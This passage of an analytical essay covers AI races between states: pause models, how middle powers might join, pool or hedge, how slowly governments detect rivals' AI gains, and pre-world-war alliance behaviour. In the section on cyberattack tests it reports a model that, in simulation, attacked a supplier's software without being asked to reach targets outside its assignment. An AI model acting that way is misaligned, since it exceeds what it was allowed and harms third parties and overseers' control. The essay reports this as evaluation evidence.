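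Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a mutual pause are limited but improving, because governments and the public worry more about losing control of AI than they did in 2023. Their evidence includes an American executive order, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed, and a network of government AI safety institutes. Those steps show concern, but none stopped a major developer from building a stronger model, so they are weak evidence that any government puts C high enough to give up a lead.

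### What two-player models leave out

A two-player model cannot represent external balancing, because neither state has anyone to ally with. The models of Katzke and Futerman and of Roussel and colleagues also give the follower no option of joining the leader, so they can show when a follower would race but not that it would choose racing over bandwagoning.

Roussel and colleagues justify the simplification by pointing to the concentration of computing infrastructure and talent. That is reasonable for judging who could build superintelligence first, but less so for judging who could stop it. Taiwan and the Netherlands could delay an American project by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, without attacking anything. They might have a reason to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would justifiably alarm a state's allies, who would also suffer if that state lost control of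 the AI.

Having more states involved would not necessarily increase resistance to the leader. Sabotaging the leader would protect every country that fears it, but the leader will retaliate against the one it blames, so each has a reason to wait for another to act. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to make a mutual pause harder. A pause between the United States and China would be worth less to both if a third country could keep developing AI.

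War games can include more players and let them choose options a modeler did not think of. Katzke and Futerman cite one by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) about a race to radically transformative AI, in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The result supports the claim that followers resist, and suggests they may do so through open war as well as covert sabotage.

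Wargames about an AI race give limited support to the claim that rivals will balance. Their designers decide how powerful the AI becomes and how much each side knows about the others, which are the main points in dispute between people who expect balancing and people who don't. Players who know the game is about an AI race are also more likely to treat a rival's breakthrough as an emergency than a cabinet that learns of it from a doubtful intelligence report. And players can order a strike on a data center without risking a real nuclear war, so games probably overstate how readily governments would attack.

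## What weaker states are advised to do: join, pool or hedge

China can try to copy, outlast or sabotage an American AI project. Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands can do little of this, so most advice to them is about living with a technology that others control. They can join the leader, pool their resources or hedge.

### Joining the leader

The joining strategy is usually called managed dependence, as in the United States Studies Centre's proposal for Australia, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, defends the strategy in detail in *Import Imperatives* (2026). He argues that middle powers need frontier models because firms with worse AI will lose business to firms with better AI, and because hostile states and criminals will have AI that is nearly as good as the best. He thinks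 middle powers have to buy these models because they can't build them, since even their most ambitious projects aim at the capacity the United States had a year earlier.

Ordinary subscriptions won't do, in his view, because the companies that sell them are young and still change their prices and products often. He wants governments to negotiate national agreements with the developers that cover three dangers:

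- A supplier raises its prices or keeps back its best version. The protection is software that lets a customer swap one company's model for another's.
- A supplier runs short of computing capacity and serves its own country or its own research first. Nobody can stockpile AI like oil, so the buyer needs access to data centers in several places, ideally including some at home.
- A supplier cuts the buyer off. Full protection would be ruinously expensive, but a country can run its most sensitive applications in secure data centers of its own and keep a weaker model from a trusted ally, such as the French company Mistral, in reserve.

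A country buying access to American AI needs something to offer in return. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs a podcast, that the best general bargain is compute for access. The country builds data centers to relieve American companies' shortage of computing capacity, and the companies guarantee it access to frontier models on terms at least as good as American businesses get. Forethought, a research group, argues that allies have another asset, because the United States needs their help to beat China. It advises them to help the United States win and make sure they are rewarded with access to new technology, including military technology, though it admits that securing the reward is the hard part.

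Joining is cheaper than the alternatives and works sooner, since signing a contract takes much less time than building an AI industry. But agreements can fail. The technology deal between Britain and the United States, the arrangement closest to what Leicht wanted, had stalled by February 2026.

In *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht writes that the American administration issued its June 2026 order out of domestic concern about cybersecurity and never seriously considered the effect on allies. Bargaining power can deter a government that is weighing whether to hurt its partner, but it is much less useful when the government isn't thinking about the partner. Leicht concedes that no economic incentive truly binds an administration like this one.

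### Leverage or vassalage

The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the bargain itself. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026), she criticizes a later essay by Leicht that proposes a partnership in which American AI companies would supply the models and European manufacturers would supply factory data and industrial expertise. Leicht expects each side to need the other too much to cheat it.

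Caffarra replies that the proposal leaves unclear who would control the combined system once a factory and a model are integrated. She thinks Europe has already lost this contest in cloud computing, and that the partnership would extend the same dependence "from the cloud into the factory." She also complains that people who promote such ideas in Brussels disclose too little about their funding. Leicht has co-written a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

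Who is right in this dispute depends on how each side's bargaining position changes after the deal. A data center is hard to move, so hosting one can give a country more influence once the owner has paid for it. Sharing factory data has the opposite effect. Once a company has trained its model on the data, it no longer needs to ask for it, and a manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around that model will find it expensive to stop using it. Caffarra's charge is therefore more convincing against the industrial partnership than against compute for access. But the host's position in a compute-for-access deal is also weaker than it looks, because the data center is worth much less to the host without the models that ran in it.

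She herself recommends that Europe build its own computing infrastructure and the technology that runs on it. No European country could pay for all of that alone.

### Pooling

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the best-known case for pooling in a speech at Davos on January 20, 2026 (full text in World Economic Forum, 2026). He was talking about economic coercion in general, including tariffs, supply chains and finance. He said countries caught between great powers can compete with each other for favor or combine to create "a third path with impact" (quoted by DW). According to The Express Tribune (2026), he argued that a country that only negotiates alone with a dominant power does so from weakness.

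Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called the speech the best explanation yet from a Western head of government of how middle powers can cope, but said the doctrine needs more realism. Gideon Rachman is gloomier in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse.

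*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, applies Carney's idea to AI. The European Union would lead a group that might include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would research cheaper ways to build advanced AI, share computing facilities, and offer the results to developing countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products. The EU plans "gigafactories", each with up to 100,000 advanced chips, and would open them to members that contributed money and shared their own facilities.

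Leicht has worked out what it would take to build a frontier model this way. He estimates that a coalition would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips. Seven gigafactories, the most the EU is now seeking bids for, would hold 700,000 at the size ECFR gives, or less than a quarter of that. He puts the whole project at roughly $500 billion over four years and warns that his figures could be well off:

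| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute before the new data centers open | 25 |
| Electricity and the grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the research | 3 |

If all went well, the coalition might deploy a frontier model within two years of starting, and the United States would have that time to stop it. Washington could block chip sales to the coalition, whose best reply would be to threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. Washington could also buy off members one at a time. Leicht doubts that Britain would turn down American data centers and an exemption from export controls, and he suggests making members irreversibly commit most of their money and staff. He expects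 none of this to happen.

He is equally skeptical of building a model cheaply. If the United States restricts its best models and they matter as much as he fears, a model months behind them won't protect anyone. If it doesn't restrict them, buying is better than building. A weak national champion can also do harm, because a government that has invested in one may push its firms to use it and delay securing anything better.

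That argument doesn't cover the case that has actually occurred, in which Washington cut off access and restored it within weeks. A weaker model would have been useful in the meantime, and Leicht himself recommends keeping one in reserve. But this justifies a modest fallback, not a half-scale attempt to build a frontier model.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's AI taskforce, makes a more ambitious case for national models. It cites South Korea's steel industry, which succeeded after the World Bank had advised against it. The example shows that experts can underestimate a determined government. But Korea bought a mature technology from Japan and had years to master it, whereas a country that buys AI technology today will be behind the frontier by the time its data centers open.

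Middle powers could also pool their bargaining power instead of building models themselves. *The Future’s Not Set* describes a coalition that would trade Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment and Canadian and Norwegian energy for access to American models. The coalition would need far less money than Leicht's project and could start much sooner. Like that project, it could fail if the United States picked off its members one by one, but they would lose less.

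### Hedging

The cheapest way for a government to hedge is to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers, write its software so that it can switch models, and keep copies of open-weight models. This doesn't require a coalition. Leicht objects that open-weight models are usually a generation behind the frontier, and that Chinese developers could stop releasing them once other countries rely on them. Copies already downloaded would still work, but they would gradually fall further behind.

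Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes a more expensive version called modular sovereignty, in which members pool some capacity to keep a choice of suppliers. Countries would keep using American technology, and Chinese open-weight models where they could adapt them safely, but would build their own systems for hospitals, power grids, ports and other places where control of the software matters more than its cost. Brookings sees the best opening in robotics and industrial AI, where American companies are less established. China is already strong there, with 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, so competing on price would be hopeless.

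This would take several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings admits that the most likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. It proposes using money that governments already spend. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and if they committed part of that to AI from member countries, suppliers could borrow against the promised revenue.

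Results would come slowly. Brookings treats Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, as a starting point. Noetra plans to produce a general model around fiscal 2028 and one for robots around 2030. The venture will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even this independent capacity will depend on American permission.

*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* argues that a country can buy from many companies that all answer to one or two governments (Gupta, 2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, for example, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the region at the White House's request. The White House could have made the same request of a second American supplier.

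Washington may also refuse to let its partners hedge. Brookings discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, about Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure AI supply chains. Under the draft, membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The apparent target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover a project by Japan, South Korea and Europe. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

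### Four worlds for middle powers

Which advice is best depends on how the technology develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at Carnegie reduce the uncertainty to two variables. One is how fast the frontier advances. The other is what they call the frontier premium, meaning the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They define Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the names of their other three worlds suggest this arrangement:

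| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | Adopt for Advantage | Transform or Die |
| **Large gap** | Tiered Access | Chokepoint World |

The variables are linked. If progress comes from ever more compute, the frontier will advance quickly and the country with the most compute will extend its lead, which makes Chokepoint World more likely.

South Korea shows how the choice changes from one world to the next. It is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and has large car, ship and electronics industries. According to its science ministry, it produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. It relies on the United States for its defense.

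In Chokepoint World, South Korea should join. Its own models would fall too far behind to replace American ones, and a pooled project couldn't keep up with the frontier either. Carnegie advises countries in this world to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. Memory chips give South Korea such a position, but its leverage is limited because the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands would have more leverage, since no other country makes machines like ASML's most advanced ones.

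Pooling has its best chance under Tiered Access. The best models are well ahead and Washington decides who gets them, but progress is slow enough that a coalition could take two years to reach the frontier and still benefit. South Korea would be valuable for its memory chips but unreliable because it needs American protection, and Leicht doubts it would join at all. Seoul would probably take the best access Washington offered and consider pooling only if the terms became much worse. Pooling money would help less if the gap came from secret methods rather than the cost of compute.

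*Transform or Die* favors hedging. Good models are cheap and plentiful, so South Korea has little reason to accept restrictions in return for access, and they improve so fast that it should avoid being tied to any one supplier. But its rivals can get the same models, and the danger is that Chinese shipyards and carmakers will reorganize around each new generation of models sooner than South Korean ones do.

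Hedging is also the best option under Adopt for Advantage, and it is easier there because firms have time to adjust. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, assumes a similar world. It argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, so countries should concentrate on getting them into factories, hospitals and shipping. South Korea could use its own models for sensitive work and buy models for other work from whichever supplier was cheapest.

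A country can face two of these situations at once. South Korea's shipyards may do fine with last year's AI models while its military cyber defenders need this year's, so Seoul might hedge for its industry and bargain hard for its armed forces to get access.

Governments also have to choose before they know which scenario they face. Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every scenario, and Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also recommends specializing in one part of the chain. For South Korea, that means keeping its lead in memory chips and asking for guaranteed access to models in long-term supply deals. It would do best to ask now, while American companies need the chips and Washington still allows them to sell the models.

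## Can states see an AI gain and answer it in time?

A state that wants to answer a rival's gain in AI needs time to notice it, decide what to do, and build something or find allies. The American response to the first Soviet atomic bomb shows how much these three delays can differ. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on August 29, 1949, and an American plane collected radioactive dust from the explosion on September 3. President Truman took almost five months to order work on a hydrogen bomb, and American scientists took another 33 months to explode the first one. Noticing was by far the quickest step because a nuclear test leaves traces that cross borders, which a better AI model does not.

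### How long each step takes

The best public example of late detection comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR published the estimate in November 2026, 13 months after the speedup began, and needed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data to make it. Anthropic's staff had already said publicly that AI was speeding up their work, but nobody outside the company could check by how much.

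In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers learned this 16 weeks later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, roughly one every month or two. A foreign government that learned of the July models from METR would have been one or two models behind by then.

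States can decide quickly after a shock. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for Germany's armed forces, and parliament approved it a little over three months later. A parliament is unlikely to act that fast in response to a rise in AI test scores.

Building times vary more. xAI says it built the first stage of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, in 122 days, using an empty factory. Construction of a data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began in June 2024, and the first buildings were running in September 2025. Chip plants take much longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. So a state that can buy chips might respond within a year or so, while a state that has to make its own needs several years, and longer if it can't buy the chipmaking machines.

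Even joining an existing alliance takes time. Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO on the same day in May 2022. Finland joined in less than 11 months, but Sweden waited almost 22 because Turkey and Hungary delayed its entry. War can make governments act much faster. Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to fight together 20 days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, though by then German troops were deep inside Soviet territory.

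### What the delay costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs three months to notice a gain, six to decide on an answer and 12 to carry it out. The total of 21 months is about as long as Sweden's entry into NATO took and much shorter than British rearmament in the 1930s. If the leader's capability doubles every *d* months and the answer takes *t* months, the leader's capability grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in that time. The leader is only 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as a rival that stays *L* months behind on the same path.

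| Leader's capability doubles every | Leader's growth in 21 months | Leader's advantage over a rival four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 38 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 57 times | 2.2 times |

The rival looks hopelessly behind in the middle column because that column assumes it does nothing for 21 months and then reaches the leader's old level. But China trains new models the whole time. If it stays four months behind the United States, the faster doubling does it little harm.

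A rival can keep improving and still fall further behind. Suppose it starts four months behind, and its capability doubles every seven months while the leader's doubles every four. After 21 months, the leader has gone from 2 times to about 9.5 times as capable as the rival, and the rival is 13 months behind. The dispute over balancing therefore depends on whether lags stay constant. They will grow if the leader's best models do its research and rivals can't use them, but will hold steady if rivals can keep copying and stealing what the leader develops.

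Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025, it had put the lag for open-weight models, which include Meta's as well as Chinese ones, at about three months. Neither series suggests a steadily growing lead. But both compare only released models, and both end before most of the speedup that METR found inside Anthropic. If the American lead has grown since then in unreleased models, these figures would not show it.

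A government can also shorten its own delay by deciding in advance what it would do at a given level of foreign capability. That would save the six months in the middle of the illustration, and a leader doubling every four months would grow 13-fold instead of 38-fold. This preparation needs no technical breakthrough, but it does need a sign of foreign capability that ministers would trust.

### How fast AI is improving

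The doubling times in the table come from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in May 2026 using METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80% of the time.

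These estimates depend on the tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because older models scored worse on the new set and some recent ones scored better (METR, 2026). This difference hardly matters to a rival four months behind, but over 21 months it raises the implied growth from about 15 times to about 29 times.

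METR also ran short of long tasks, so by May 2026 it considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from harder tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra 11 weeks earlier. METR warns on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure models some time after their release or skip them, so even a government that relies on the best-known public measure will often learn of gains late.

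An independent check supports METR's trend more than its individual horizon estimates. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The delay model needs only the doubling time, so this result is mostly reassuring. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more capable people, which could bias the doubling time too.

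A bigger problem is that most of METR's tasks have answers a computer can check. METR included some that call for judgment, such as designing new tests for AI models, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed test useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at the company in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Progress was rapid, but a model that completes about half of its three-hour tasks is still far from reliably completing tasks that take a working week.

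Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, rivals have more time than the table suggests. But OpenAI warned, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), that researchers may have given the models different tasks as they improved. If researchers now delegate harder tasks, the internal figures understate progress.

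None of these numbers measures national power, so the 38 in the table doesn't directly measure how many times stronger the leader's forces would be. Doubling the time a model can work from half a week to a week might add almost nothing to its usefulness to an army, or it might be just enough for the model to break into a well-defended network from start to finish. A decisive strategic advantage might come from an increase in task length that looks ordinary on METR's chart, or it might not come at all.

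Cyberattack tests come closest to measuring military use directly. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported tests of a prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model attacked a supplier's software without being asked, to reach targets outside its assignment. It completed the attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large change between two models within a single year, but the result mixes ability with willingness to exceed instructions, so it doesn't show that Astra is nearly five times as good at hacking.

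Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale, shows a less dramatic change. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is about 17% faster. Using Anthropic's version of the same index, METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points to one reason for the difference. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and on public models alone one can still argue that the pace has barely changed apart from a single jump.

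### What outsiders can see

A government can see much of another country's AI hardware. Satellites photograph data centers and their power supplies, and customs records and company accounts give some idea of who buys chips. Estimates based on these sources can be well off for China, but they would probably still reveal a huge new project.

An analyst in Beijing who counted Anthropic's chips would have had no reason to think the pace of its progress had doubled. METR's researchers were confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute, and they attributed most of it to AI itself. Arnold's worry that a state watching hardware could miss a better design was about China, but the best evidence for it now comes from an American company.

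Military AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure with few other uses, whereas civilian and military AI are often identical in function (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). To find out what a data center is for, a state would have to look into another country's military and economic secrets. The data center's owner could also switch it from serving customers to military research without changing anything a satellite can see.

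Even invited inspectors can tell the public only part of what they learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, conceded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." A foreign government that trusted the published report would therefore have underestimated that acceleration.

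Insiders can be wrong as well, so a spy who accurately reports their opinions can still mislead his government. Anthropic employees using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's progress had only about doubled. Either they overestimated the help or most of it went into work that did not improve the models.

A company can control what outsiders learn about its AI, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model. In October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, the same one behind its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians could examine the proofs, many of which a computer could check. But they could not question the model, and the manuscripts did not include how OpenAI had trained it or what else it could do. Until OpenAI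 chose to publish, a foreign ministry could have learned of this ability only from a leak or a spy.

Allies can sometimes see AI gains more clearly than rivals can. The British institute tested Astra before its release, which no Chinese agency could have done openly. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies decide whether to give groups like METR access, and that the six METR employees due to get access like that of Anthropic's staff will get it because Anthropic offered it. An ally that relies on voluntary access can lose it when it most needs it.

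Experts draw different conclusions from the difficulty of seeing rivals' AI progress. Rendall and colleagues fear that two states could judge the balance of power differently and both go to war expecting to win, perhaps after one has secretly compromised the other's networks. Sarah Kreps also sees uncertainty as the main danger, but she thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers the speed itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument has a weakness when applied to balancing because it requires both speed and transparency, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that competition makes companies faster but more secretive.

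### Why states show or hide what they have

A government that leads in AI may want its rivals to know, because they can't fear a weapon they don't know about. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, explains that a state that shows a "clandestine capability" gains political influence but helps its rival find a countermeasure. Such capabilities work only as long as the enemy doesn't understand them. Green and Long expect states to show more when others could duplicate the capability anyway and when the rival's ability to respond is in doubt.

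Their cases are from the Cold War. An earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017), describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept quiet about it. When a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. East German intelligence described another American program, CANOPY WING, for electronically disrupting Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could probably have cheaply fixed the weaknesses it exploited. By contrast, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The United States had other methods of interception, and the Soviet air defense forces were too rigid to change their communications quickly.

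By this logic a state should hide a newly found flaw in an enemy's software, because the enemy can repair the flaw once it learns of it. A frontier model is a harder case because Green and Long's two conditions conflict. Other developers will probably duplicate the model within months, which favors showing it, but China can respond, which favors secrecy about how it works. Governments watching the leader will therefore probably know a lot about its general models and very little about the particular attacks those models have made possible, although the attacks may matter more in a war.

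A state can also reveal what it is able to do while keeping the technical details secret, as James Holmes of the Naval War College notes in *Article Review 145* (2020), a review of Green and Long. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. OpenAI did much the same as Holmes describes with its mathematics model, revealing what it could do but not the technical details.

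Concealing a method may not work for as long in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and hid the raw reasoning from users. About four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had comparable scores on several tests. A rival can decide how to use its chips just from knowing that an approach works. In *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that technology spreads. Anthropic cited a similar risk to explain its redactions.

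The capabilities a leading state reveals can mislead its rivals. Holmes notes that Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas in full view and looked more formidable than American ships, which kept better missiles inside their hulls. Mahnken adds in *Selective Disclosure* that states may reveal a weapon so that rivals waste money defending against something they only partly understand. A rival could easily exhaust the resources of a state that reacted to every impressive AI demonstration.

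Secrecy also has drawbacks for the leader. Holmes notes that forces that never practice with a hidden weapon may use it badly. Green and Long describe war games in which officers without clearance had to trust that secret programs would work. One player called these programs "magic pixie dust." A general would find it just as hard to plan for using a secret AI system.

Companies decide most of what is revealed about AI progress. They advertise good results to win customers and investors, but keep secret the methods that competitors would copy. Foreign governments can therefore learn more about AI gains than they could about a secret weapons program. If the US government took over the leading projects, as Aschenbrenner expected, much of that advertising would probably stop, and rivals would take longer to notice each gain.

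## Buck-passing and chain-ganging before the two world wars

A government that notices a rival's gain in time may still leave another state to resist it, which political scientists call buck-passing. The opposite mistake is chain-ganging, in which an ally pulls a state into war because the state cannot safely let that ally lose. The name comes from prisoners chained together at the ankle, who all go over a cliff if one does.

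In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) tried to explain why Europe's great powers chain-ganged before the First World War and passed the buck before the Second, although Germany was the main threat both times. Their explanation depends on how quickly leaders expect a war to be decided, so it also yields a prediction about AI.

### The theory

Waltz argued that chain-ganging and buck-passing both come from having several great powers. Allies of roughly equal strength need each other, so neither can credibly threaten to stay out of a war if the other acts recklessly. But each power can also hope that another will stop the aggressor, and a state that stays out of the fighting ends up stronger than those that fought. Waltz's theory therefore predicts that states will do too much or too little for their allies, but not which.

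To settle this, Christensen and Snyder borrowed an idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who had studied what happens when attack is easier than defense, or the reverse. Their theory works in three steps:

1. Leaders form a belief about whether attackers or defenders would win a war. They get it mainly from the last big war and from their generals, who tend to favor attack when civilians don't control them.
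2. If attack seems stronger, an ally could lose within weeks, before late help reached it. States therefore promise support in advance, whatever the quarrel is about, and fight at full strength from the first day.
3. If defense seems stronger, an ally can probably hold out alone, and even a victorious attacker will be exhausted. States therefore wait.

| | Defense seems stronger | Attack seems stronger |
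|---|---|---|
| **Several great powers** | Buck-passing | Chain-ganging |
| **Two great powers** | Neither | Neither |

Neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing should occur when there are only two great powers, because a superpower can survive the loss of a small ally and has no ally strong enough to take on the other superpower in its place. Christensen and Snyder think having only two great powers makes these mistakes less likely but not impossible. They blame the superpowers' overreactions during the Cold War on domestic politics and mistaken ideas.

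The beliefs don't have to be true. According to Christensen and Snyder, leaders were almost exactly wrong both times. They expected quick victories in 1914, when trenches and firepower favored the defender, and a slow war in 1939, when tanks and aircraft had made attacking much easier.

### The alliances of 1914

Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879, and France and Russia since the early 1890s. Germany's war plan linked the two alliances. Alfred von Schlieffen, who led the German General Staff until the end of 1905, wanted to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. His mentor, the elder Moltke, had preferred to hold France off behind fortifications and make a limited attack on Russia, which might have kept a war over the Balkans in eastern Europe, but Schlieffen thought the French would break through. His plan meant that any war with Russia would begin with an attack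 on France, and it left so few German troops in the east that Germany needed Austria-Hungary's army more than before.

France also became more committed to Russia. It had given Russia little support in a Balkan crisis in 1909, and Russia did just as little to support France in its confrontation with Germany over Morocco in 1911. After that, French leaders worried more about fighting Germany alone than about being dragged into a Balkan war. When Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army in November 1912, Raymond Poincaré, then prime minister, told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. His war minister complained to a Russian officer that Russia's response was too weak.

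Russia provides the best evidence for the theory. In 1910 its General Staff expected Germany to attack Russia first in a war over the Balkans, yet it resisted French requests for an early Russian offensive. A few years later it expected Germany to attack France first and agreed to the offensive. If states helped their allies only when they thought they would be attacked next, the Russians would have done the reverse. Christensen and Snyder explain the change by citing planning documents in which the Russians began to express fear that France would collapse at once and make a separate peace.

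In July 1914 these commitments turned a local war into a European one within a week. Germany had promised Austria-Hungary its support on July 5 and 6, after a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, and Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30. Germany declared war on Russia on August 1 and on France on August 3. Its invasion of Belgium on August 4 brought Britain into the war. To take pressure off France, Russia then invaded East Prussia before its army was ready and lost a force of about 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

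Britain did less, as the theory predicts for a state protected by the Channel and a large navy. It made no firm promise to fight until the last moment, sent about four divisions at first, and let France and Russia do most of the fighting on land until 1916. Italy fits the theory less well. It had been allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary since 1882, but it argued that the treaty did not cover a war of aggression, stayed neutral, and joined the other side in 1915.

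### British, French and Soviet choices, 1935 to 1940

In May 1935 France and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of mutual assistance but never agreed on a military plan to go with it. A similar Soviet treaty with Czechoslovakia applied only if France helped first. When German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland in March 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead, but neither country acted.

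France had its best opportunity to fight Germany in September 1938, when Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia. Czechoslovakia had 34 good divisions behind strong fortifications, and beating them would have taken most of the German army. Only eight German divisions would have been left to face France, and the French would have outnumbered them seven to one. Germany's western fortifications were only 5% complete, with 517 bunkers. Yet France and Britain agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Czech border regions. They went to war over Poland a year later, when Germany had 35 divisions and 11,283 bunkers in the west.

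Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to a change in what Britain was willing to do. In 1938 it offered France no help in a war to defend Czechoslovakia. By the summer of 1939 it had guaranteed Poland and was expanding its army, so the French could expect British troops about six months after war began. The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, knew that Poland would fall but thought its resistance would give the British time to start arriving.

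Each ally also tried to get the other to do more. French leaders chose not to extend the Maginot Line, their chain of border fortresses, to the sea, partly because an open route through Belgium would force Britain to help defend it. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war secretary, wanted to announce that no British army would ever come, so that France would finish the line at its own expense.

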